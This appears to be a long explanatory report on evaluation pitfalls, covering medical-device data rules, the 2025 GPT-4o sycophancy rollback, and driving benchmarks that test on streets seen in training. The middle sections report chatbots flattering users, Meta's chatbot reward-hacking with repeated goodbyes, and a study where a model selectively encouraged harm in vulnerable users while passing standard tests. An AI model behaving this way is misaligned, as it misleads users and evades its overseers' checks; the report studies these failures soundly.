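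The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a more detailed specification, IEC PAS 63621, in March 2026. Under IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), a manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for its data, justify them and check the data against them. It must also document how the data cover the intended patients and conditions of use, and keep the test data, which IEC calls verification data, separate from the rest. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it, and the specification lapses after four years if IEC doesn't replace it.

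The FDA also issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that companies applying for authorisation explain how they collected their data, set the reference standard and kept test data independent. FDA guidance is not legally binding, whether draft or final.

These documents all concern medical devices, so they apply to a hospital's alarm only if it counts as one. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that decision-support software that gives a risk score should be regulated as a device. But MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that hospitals were using sepsis tools the agency had not reviewed. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, and a vendor now has to check its alarm against the revised version.

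If the alarm doesn't count as a device, the hospital has to check it. The hospital may also have to choose the training data, because the new Epic model can learn from local records. The hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study trained their model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then ran it on patients from 2024 without showing staff its alarms before deciding whether to use it. A hospital that does the same can also count how many alarms come before clinicians first order tests or treatment.

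## A chatbot update trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

Chatbot developers have much the same problem as the makers of sepsis alarms. They have no record of which answer to a question was best, so they train on people's opinions of the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the opinions it trained ChatGPT on. It withdrew the resulting update within days because the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear.

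### From ratings to behaviour

The ratings come in during post-training. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

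If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Users' thumbs-up ratings apply to one answer at a time, so a reward model trained on them can instead predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up.

Developers then tune the chatbot to write answers that score well, while limiting how far it moves from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of this tuning:

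new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × r) ÷ a constant

Here β is the strength of the tuning, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With a large β, the chatbot nearly always gives the higher-scoring answer, even if the scores are close. A slight but consistent bias in the labels can therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

A thumbs-up is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is good. Raters usually approve of answers that are true and useful, but they may also approve of answers that agree with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to win approval by agreeing with users.

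### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

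The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it doesn't explain what the primary signal measures.

The company's prepared tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

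No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made this work part of its release checks. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, even though a few experts were uneasy, and later called this "the wrong call".

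The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had been trained on. A model trained to get approval will tend to get it in a test too, whether or not its answers have improved. A pedestrian detector's test score is inflated in a similar way when the test labels leave out the same people as the training labels.

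OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, tested and released, but it is inferring the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the new signal and compare the two, and neither account reports such a comparison. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but not in general.

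The two accounts also describe the ratings differently. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter one, describes them as a normal part of training and blames the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account describes them as an additional signal introduced in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

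OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to let users opt in to early trials, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests are the most useful of these changes because they measure the failure directly.

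### How the weight on user ratings changes the answer

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. The chatbot can give an honest answer about the risk or a flattering one about the user's courage. In this invented example, expert graders approve of the honest answer 90% of the time and the flattering one 60% of the time. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the honest answers and 90% of the flattering ones. The chatbot's reward is a weighted average, where w is the weight on user ratings:

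reward = (1 − w) × expert approval + w × thumbs-up share

Both answers are equally likely before tuning, and β is 20.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward, honest answer | Reward, flattering answer | Flattering answers after tuning | Thumbs-up share in a user trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.2% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 2% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 12% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 50% | 80% |
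| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 88% | 88% |

At a weight of 0.4, the honest answer leads by 0.10. The odds in its favour are e^(20 × 0.10), or about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot flatters the user 12% of the time. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 adds less than two percentage points of flattery, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 38. A team that increased the weight in small steps could see little change at first and then a large increase in flattery. The thumbs-up share, in the last column, rises throughout, so a team that judged the chatbot by it would choose the highest weight.

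Stronger tuning can reduce or increase flattery, depending on the weight. Doubling β to 40 cuts the share of flattering answers from 12% to 2% at a weight of 0.4, but raises it from 88% to 98% at a weight of 0.8.

### How much raters like flattery

The example assumes that users clearly prefer the flattering answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of such a preference. The researchers used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of answers, which paid workers had compared, by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the workers chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely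 to be chosen.

They then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a convincing flattering answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the flattering answer, but chose flattery 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the team had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts and the raters couldn't look anything up.

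Shapira and colleagues found a similar split in publicly available reward models, which learn from raters' judgements. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. When they had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, generating more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

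More recent evidence suggests that the bias in the ratings is small on average and depends on who is rating and what they are asked. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human choices. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

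| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because it occurs when the user is right, but a reward model could still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general. The last column is more worrying for a company that relies on its own users' ratings, since Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like those users. The datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so differences between the raters may not fully explain the results.

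Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is greater when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake in the question. This would make thumbs-up ratings especially risky. The researchers haven't tested the conjecture, and the table supports it only in part, since Chatbot Arena has the largest gap on invalid moral claims but not overall.

People seem to like flattery about their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Users therefore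 gave higher ratings to the version that gave them worse advice.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the preference. Cheng and colleagues told the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and a tactful, balanced answer might have earned better ratings. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

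### Training on user feedback

Meta has published results from a method close to OpenAI's. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. They trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then tuned three versions of a chatbot, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying the weight for hearts, and tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

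| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was trying to continue the conversation. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The safety score also fell in both tuned versions, and the reward model for hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

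This is the best public evidence of how giving user ratings more weight affects a real chatbot, but Han and colleagues didn't measure how much more sycophantic the chatbot became. The update changed the chatbot's manner for all users to get more hearts from the few who leave them, and the gain was tiny in absolute terms. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of answers, so a 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000.

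An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the change. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent, which made them easier to recognise than real people might be. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations could have similar clues.

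### Who the raters are

Paid raters are a selected group too. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The team then tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Answers from models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those from models tuned on men's. Scores for emotional awareness differed by about five points between models tuned on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and between models tuned on White and Black raters' ratings.

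The form of the rating had an effect of similar size. Tuning on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 20 for yes-or-no ratings, the kind a thumbs button collects. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so part of the difference may come from having less data. How the team handled disagreement between raters mattered more, since majority voting reduced toxicity by only 16 points.

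ChatGPT users choose whether to rate an answer. If those who do resemble Meta's raters, they are a very small share of users and mostly rate certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. OpenAI's accounts of the update don't give the share of answers that were rated or describe the users who rated them.

### The case for user ratings

User ratings cost the developer almost nothing and come from real conversations, including kinds that nobody thought to write a test for. Han and colleagues argue that the judgements of paid annotators, who follow a company's guidelines, may not match what users want. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the hearts that users actually gave. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second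 week. These findings support using hearts to predict whether people will enjoy a chatbot, but people can enjoy and return to one that gives them bad advice, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

Removing user ratings wouldn't remove sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found the same bias in paid workers' choices, and AI judges can also have it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. Its instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model with 20 values they expected to cause trouble. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasised a value, compared with 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising a value sometimes increased inappropriate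 agreement and sometimes reduced it.

Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, takes a stricter view in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He calls it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. A reasonable compromise is to use the ratings to find problems instead of as a reward. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An expert can read the conversation and decide whether the chatbot made a mistake or the user disliked a correct answer.

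### Repairs and the evidence for them

The simplest fix is to give hearts less weight in the reward. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, but helpfulness still fell by 4% and the use of "bye" nearly tripled. They suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that already score well for helpfulness, but haven't tried this.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. They prove which penalty changes the tuned chatbot least while keeping sycophancy from rising above its level before tuning. In the restaurant example with a weight of 0.8, the penalty would be 0.10, equal to the flattering answer's lead. The chatbot would then flatter the user 50% of the time, as it did before tuning, so the penalty wouldn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. The method also requires software that reliably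 detects agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy.

Other fixes have helped only partly. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scores. This reduced sycophancy somewhat, but left far more of it than a perfect judge would have. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training and used AI judges to filter out harmful conversations. Both methods worked in some settings, but the filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation, and the safety examples improved test scores more than behaviour.

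Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance between cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong. These changes would address the cause directly, but they analysed existing labels and didn't train a model on rebalanced ones.

Testing before release has better support, because sycophancy now varies so much between models that a test can easily distinguish them. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 3,298 test messages. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate by seven percentage points on average, and by 21 for GPT-4o mini. Developers whose chatbots store memories of users should therefore run the test with memory switched on.

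### What a justification would have contained

OpenAI explained its choice of label only after the update had failed. The FDA requires makers of sepsis software like the ImmunoScore to justify theirs before they sell it. A comparable document for the thumbs-up signal would have had to include:

- what a thumbs-up is supposed to indicate, such as a correct answer or just a pleasant one
- what share of answers users rate, and in which kinds of conversation
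- how often experts agree with the ratings, with a separate figure for conversations in which the user is mistaken or plans something harmful
- the weight on the signal, and the results of training with other weights, including zero
- the result of a sycophancy test that doesn't use thumbs ratings

The expert comparison would probably have revealed the most. It needs only a few hundred rated conversations, and a high share of thumbs-up ratings on answers that endorse bad plans would have been a clear warning.

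The data rules in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, which a general chatbot usually isn't. Annex XI is more relevant because it lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, including their main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how they obtained and selected the data. A reward for thumbs-up ratings fits that description well. This duty began in August 2025, after the incident, and models already on the market by then, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must give the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, and the Act doesn't specify how closely a label must match what it stands for.

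## Driving benchmarks that test on streets seen in training

A test of a self-driving car can be too similar to its training if both use the same streets. Research cars drive repeatedly through the same few districts, and several widely used benchmarks put one drive down a street in the training data and another drive down the same street in the test data.

### What a split by recording session protects against

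Driving data is recorded in short continuous sequences. nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 1,000 of them, with two labelled pictures per second. Splitting the pictures at random would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, as with the 30 frames of one traffic sign, so the makers of driving datasets usually split by recording session and keep each sequence whole. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, call this an easy way to ensure that the same vehicle is not in the same position in the training and test data. This split is reasonable for a model that detects vehicles, because the traffic on a street changes from day to day.

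nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometres, so its cars passed the same kerbs, crossings and buildings many times. The streets hardly change between visits, and splitting the data by session puts some visits in the training set and others in the test set.

Shared streets clearly matter much more when a model has to predict things that stay in place, such as the road layout, than when it has to detect objects. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) trained SparseDrive on the usual nuScenes split and on one with separate streets for training and testing. With separate streets, its score for drawing the road layout fell by 59%, while its detection score fell by about a fifth, from 0.418 to 0.328. The two splits have different test scenes, which may explain some of the fall in detection. Shared streets probably still have some effect on detection, although *Polymap*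 (2025) argues that they have none, since different objects appear on the same road at different times.

### Predicting a road map from camera pictures

A self-driving car can get the layout of the road by locating itself on a stored map or by estimating the layout from sensor data. The second method is called online mapping. The model receives pictures from cameras around the car and draws the nearby lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, typically in an area of 60 by 30 metres.

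Dataset makers take the labels for this task from a detailed map they already have, so two pictures taken at the same spot a month apart have almost the same label. A model can learn to recognise a building or a road sign and reproduce the map that went with it in training, although the benchmark is supposed to measure how well the model estimates the map from the pictures.

Lilja and colleagues measured how often validation and test samples in two driving datasets were recorded near places in the training data. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%. They then split both datasets again so that training, validation and test data came from different streets, which reduced the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse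 2.

They scored the models out of 100 with mean average precision (mAP), the measure used for the sign detector, but here a line counts as correct if it is close enough to the real one. The distance between two lines is the average distance from points on each line to the nearest point on the other. They averaged the scores for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, so a road edge drawn 0.7 metres from its true position counts as wrong at the first limit and correct at the other two.

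The table shows the results for MapTRv2, a leading model at the time. The last column gives the average scores from holding out whole cities or districts in turn.

| Dataset | Original split | Separate streets | Separate cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

The original splits suggest that MapTRv2 works a little better on nuScenes than on Argoverse 2. When the training and test streets are separate, its nuScenes score is less than half its Argoverse 2 score. Lilja and colleagues conclude that nuScenes is too small for training such models. Argoverse 2 covers about 17 square kilometres, so its training data includes many more places.

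Memory explains only part of the fall, because a new district can also have road shapes that the model has never seen. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) separated the two causes by comparing test places near the training data with more distant places whose road shapes were equally familiar. MapTRv2's median error was still 25% larger at the distant places in nuScenes, and 7% larger in Argoverse 2. For another model, MapQR, the gap in nuScenes was 57%. Errors also grew as road shapes became less familiar, even where no training data came from nearby. A low score on separate streets therefore reflects both the loss of memorised streets and real difficulty with new roads, and that difficulty would also affect a car in a new city.

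### Roads that no camera could see

The clearest sign that a model has memorised a street is that it correctly draws features hidden from its cameras. In one nuScenes example, a model trained on the original split drew a side branch leading to a parallel road that was not visible in any of the images. It also drew the lane divider on the far side of a row of trucks and barriers. The model used only the current images, so it could not have seen these features a moment earlier. The same model drew neither feature when it was trained on streets separate from the test streets.

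A model can sometimes guess a hidden feature from what its cameras see, without having seen the street in training. Lilja and colleagues point out that the width of a road may indicate where a hidden divider runs. Poh and colleagues give a better idea of how much a model can guess. They measured the intersection over union between the real road and the road drawn by DiffusionDrive, a driving model that also draws a map, in the 65% of the map area that its cameras could not see.

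| DiffusionDrive's training data | Visible road | Hidden road |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 0.659 | 0.654 |
| Separate streets | 0.538 | 0.480 |

The version trained on separate streets drew hidden road less accurately than visible road, as one would expect. The version trained on the original split drew both equally well, and drew hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones.

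A model that has memorised streets can also reproduce the map's mistakes. In one of Lilja and colleagues' examples, lane dividers near the car were visible in the pictures but missing from the official map. The model trained on separate streets drew them, and they counted as errors in the test. Poh and colleagues found similar cases in which models trained on the original split left out drivable ground that the cameras showed but the map omitted. If a city moves a lane, a model that relies on memory might draw the old one.

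### Design choices that looked better than they were

The models ranked in largely the same order when tested on streets not seen in training, which gives some support to earlier work that used the original splits only to compare methods. The new tests gave less support to earlier findings about individual design choices.

One such choice is how to convert camera images into a view from above. An earlier study found that the GKT method worked best for the model MapTR on the original nuScenes split. When the training and test streets were separate, GKT scored 19.0 and two alternatives scored 20.6 and 21.0, but these differences were too small to show which method was best. Another choice is whether to train MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well. Doing so added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split, but with separate streets it gave no significant gain on nuScenes and none on Argoverse 2.

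The original split was most misleading about the value of more data. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many pictures from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on separate streets. Adding the validation data to the training data supplied about 20% more pictures, this time from new streets, and raised the test score by 2.5 points. A company that trusted the original split might have spent its labelling budget on more pictures of streets it already had.

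Some researchers now test mainly on streets kept separate from those used in training. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses Lilja and colleagues' separate streets as its main test and reports 35.3 mAP on nuScenes and 63.3 on Argoverse 2, ahead of the seven earlier models it compares. Others still publish scores on the original split so that readers can compare them with older work. For a model that also uses aerial pictures, *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on separate streets. The model scored 54.0 at the few places in the original split that lay outside the training area, almost the same as on separate streets, so the 84.4 is a poor guide to how it would do on a new road.

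### Models that plan the driving

A wrong map doesn't necessarily make a car drive badly. Many newer systems are end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into a path for the car. The standard benchmark for them is NAVSIMv1, which uses scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The model is given one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator follows the plan and gives it a score of up to 100 for progress, comfort and distance from other traffic. Leaving the road or causing a serious collision can reduce the scene's score to zero.

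Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of NAVSIMv1's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split in which only 0.2% do, and trained four models on each split. Three of the models use cameras, and one of those also uses a laser scanner. The fourth, Ego-MLP, has no sensors and plans from the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place.

Poh and colleagues tested both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. The version trained on the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places, and the other version had not. Testing each version on its own split's test data would have been misleading, because the two test sets contain different scenes. In that comparison, the models with sensors lose only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and Ego-MLP gains 2.3.

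| Model | Score, trained on original split | Score, trained on separate streets | Loss | Loss where an original training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates the effect of changing the training data by itself, though a model with cameras may be more sensitive to the choice of streets. The last two columns are better evidence. They separate the 6,769 scenes where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction from the 1,172 where none had. The advantage of the original training data appears almost entirely in the first group, but it should appear in both if that data simply taught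 better driving. LTF's negative figure means that the version trained on separate streets did better, a result that comes from about ten drives in Singapore.

Most of the loss comes from scenes that score zero. Their share roughly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. On the remaining scenes, no model lost more than 1.4 points. Some of the failures are less serious than a score of zero suggests. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, two models planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left, which took them out of the drivable area and cut their scores from 98% of the maximum to zero. About half of DrivoR's loss comes from leaving the road by less than half a metre, while the largest part of DiffusionDrive's comes from leaving it by more than that.

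DiffusionDrive and LTF normally learn to draw a map alongside planning, so they could have learned the streets from the map labels. Poh and colleagues retrained both models without those labels. DiffusionDrive then lost 5.5 points instead of 5.6, and LTF lost 5.8 instead of 3.5. These were single training runs, but DrivoR, which never had map labels, also shows the effect. Removing the map labels therefore does not prevent memorisation. Models apparently learn which path to take at each place from the recorded drives themselves.

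### The Pittsburgh experiment

Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had looked for the same effect in *Driving on Memory* and not found it. Their main question was how much of a driving score depends on reacting to current traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored data from earlier drives at the same location, which contain the road layout but not the current cars and pedestrians. On NAVSIMv1 it scored 91.1 with the stored data, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. On Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer routes and traffic that the car has to deal with, it scored only 34.7 with the stored data, compared with 61.0 with cameras. They concluded that a model can score high on NAVSIM without reacting to the traffic around it.

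DrivoR might simply have learned the test locations during training. To check this, Löwens and colleagues trained the ordinary version, with cameras, on data without Pittsburgh and tested it only there. On NAVSIMv2, a newer version of the benchmark, the score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they held out two towns in Bench2Drive, the score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. For the DrivoR models they tested, they call memorised geography "an unlikely primary explanation" of the results. They think the model reads the road layout from its cameras during the test and can do the same in a new city.

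Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIMv1 with DiffusionDrive and LTF. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, both models lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain the disagreement. First, the test scenes differ. NAVSIMv2 tests a model on recorded scenes, then on artificial views that software renders from the recordings to show positions the car might have reached afterwards. These positions lie off the path that the recording car took, so a remembered path may be less useful there. Second, the models differ, since Poh and colleagues did not include DrivoR when they repeated the experiment.

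The scenes are the more likely reason. When Poh and colleagues used only NAVSIMv2's recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive lost 19 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost 16. On their own split, DrivoR also showed the effect in Pittsburgh, losing 9.1 points where a training drive had passed and 1.4 elsewhere. But chance could have played a part too. NAVSIMv2 has only 174 recorded scenes from Pittsburgh, taken from 19 drives, and Poh and colleagues' margins of error on them are at least six points in each direction. Löwens and colleagues give no margin of error for their 3.7-point rise, which could be noise.

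A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train DrivoR and LTF several times with and without Pittsburgh, then report the scores for recorded and artificial scenes separately. They would have to leave out DiffusionDrive because it needs laser data, which the artificial scenes lack. If both models lose points on recorded scenes only, then memory raises scores on those scenes but not on artificial ones. If LTF loses points on both and DrivoR on neither, the choice of model matters more than the type of scene. For now, there is strong evidence that memory raises scores on recorded scenes, but nobody has shown that it does so on artificial ones, and Löwens and colleagues' result on Bench2Drive is some evidence that it doesn't in a full simulation.

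### When testing on known streets is fair

If a company runs driverless taxis in one city and has recorded every street it serves, its cars will never meet an unknown road, so it doesn't need to know how they would perform on one. Knowing the streets also helps human drivers. *PriorEye* describes a way to give a driving model stored street-level views of its planned route, so that the model can prepare for what lies beyond the range of its sensors.

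Even so, the usual split by session would be the wrong test for this company. In NAVSIMv1, Löwens and colleagues retrieved stored data for a test scene mostly from drives several weeks before or after it, all of which were training data. A real taxi can't learn from drives that haven't happened yet, so the company should train on everything up to a certain date and test on later drives through the same streets, including streets where roadworks have moved the lanes. It would also be safer to keep the layout in a stored map than in the model's memory, because staff can inspect a map and correct it when the road changes.

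More generally, a dataset should be split so that the test data differs from the training data in the same ways that deployment will. Anything that will be new to the system in use should also be new in the test, but the test may include things from training that the system will encounter again in use.

| Planned use | Matching split |
|---|---|
| Streets already recorded, at a later date | By date, with the same streets in both sets |
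| New streets in cities already recorded | By region within each city |
| New cities | By city, holding out each one in turn |

Applying the independence property in ISO/PAS 8800 also requires knowing where the car will be used, because a shared street makes a test too easy only if the car will also drive elsewhere. A company that plans to expand needs more than one of these tests, since a good result on known streets may justify its current service but is little evidence of how the car will perform in the next city.

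### Building a geographic split

Poh and colleagues divided all the data again, as Lilja and colleagues had done for nuScenes and Argoverse 2. It would have been simpler to keep the old training data and delete every test scene too close to it, but in NAVSIMv1 that would have left only about 1,260 of the 12,146 test scenes, probably concentrated in unusual places.

Both teams assigned whole regions of each city to one set. Lilja and colleagues drew the regions by hand, with 70% of the data for training and 15% each for validation and test. They made sure each set had residential, commercial and industrial areas, and that rain, darkness and the various road features were about as common in each set as in the whole dataset. Poh and colleagues spread roundabouts, hotel drop-off zones and large intersections across all three sets. Without this balancing, a low test score might only reflect the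 type of area in the test set, such as an industrial estate.

Where a nuScenes sequence crossed the border between two regions, Lilja and colleagues cut it in two and put each part in its own set. Some pictures near the cut still show road from the other side. To check whether this mattered, they removed all validation and test pictures within 60 metres of a training picture, and the scores changed by half a point at most. A team should run this check itself, because the measured overlap depends heavily on the chosen distance. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) uses a regional split of nuScenes that still has an 11% overlap when measured within 30 metres.

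Splitting by city takes less work but gives less stable results, since there are only a few cities and they differ from one another. MapTRv2's score on Argoverse 2 ranged from 40.5 to 48.8 depending on which cities were held out, so Lilja and colleagues recommend averaging over all the combinations. Despite their name, their "city" splits of nuScenes always train on one part of Singapore and test on another. *CityGen* (2026) uses a stricter split, training only on Singapore, where cars drive on the left, and testing only on Boston, where they drive on the right.

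A geographic split can keep nearly all of a dataset's scenes, and Poh and colleagues' version of NAVSIMv1 keeps more than 99%. But the training data becomes less varied, because it no longer includes any street in the held-out regions. By Hubbertz and colleagues' measure, the road shapes in the nuScenes training data are 17% less varied in Lilja and colleagues' split than in the original. They are only 7% less varied in another geographic split, on which MapTRv2 scored 28.5, compared with 25.0 on Lilja and colleagues' split. Some of the original training data was redundant. When Hubbertz and colleagues removed training scenes with nearly identical road layouts, scores on most splits rose slightly.

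After testing, a developer can recover the lost variety by training a final model on all the data. This will probably improve the model, since adding the validation streets gained 2.5 points. But it leaves no recorded streets for a fair test of the final model, so the developer has to base the safety argument on an earlier version's score or wait for recordings from somewhere new.

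## Detectors of malicious prompts tested on the sources they learned from

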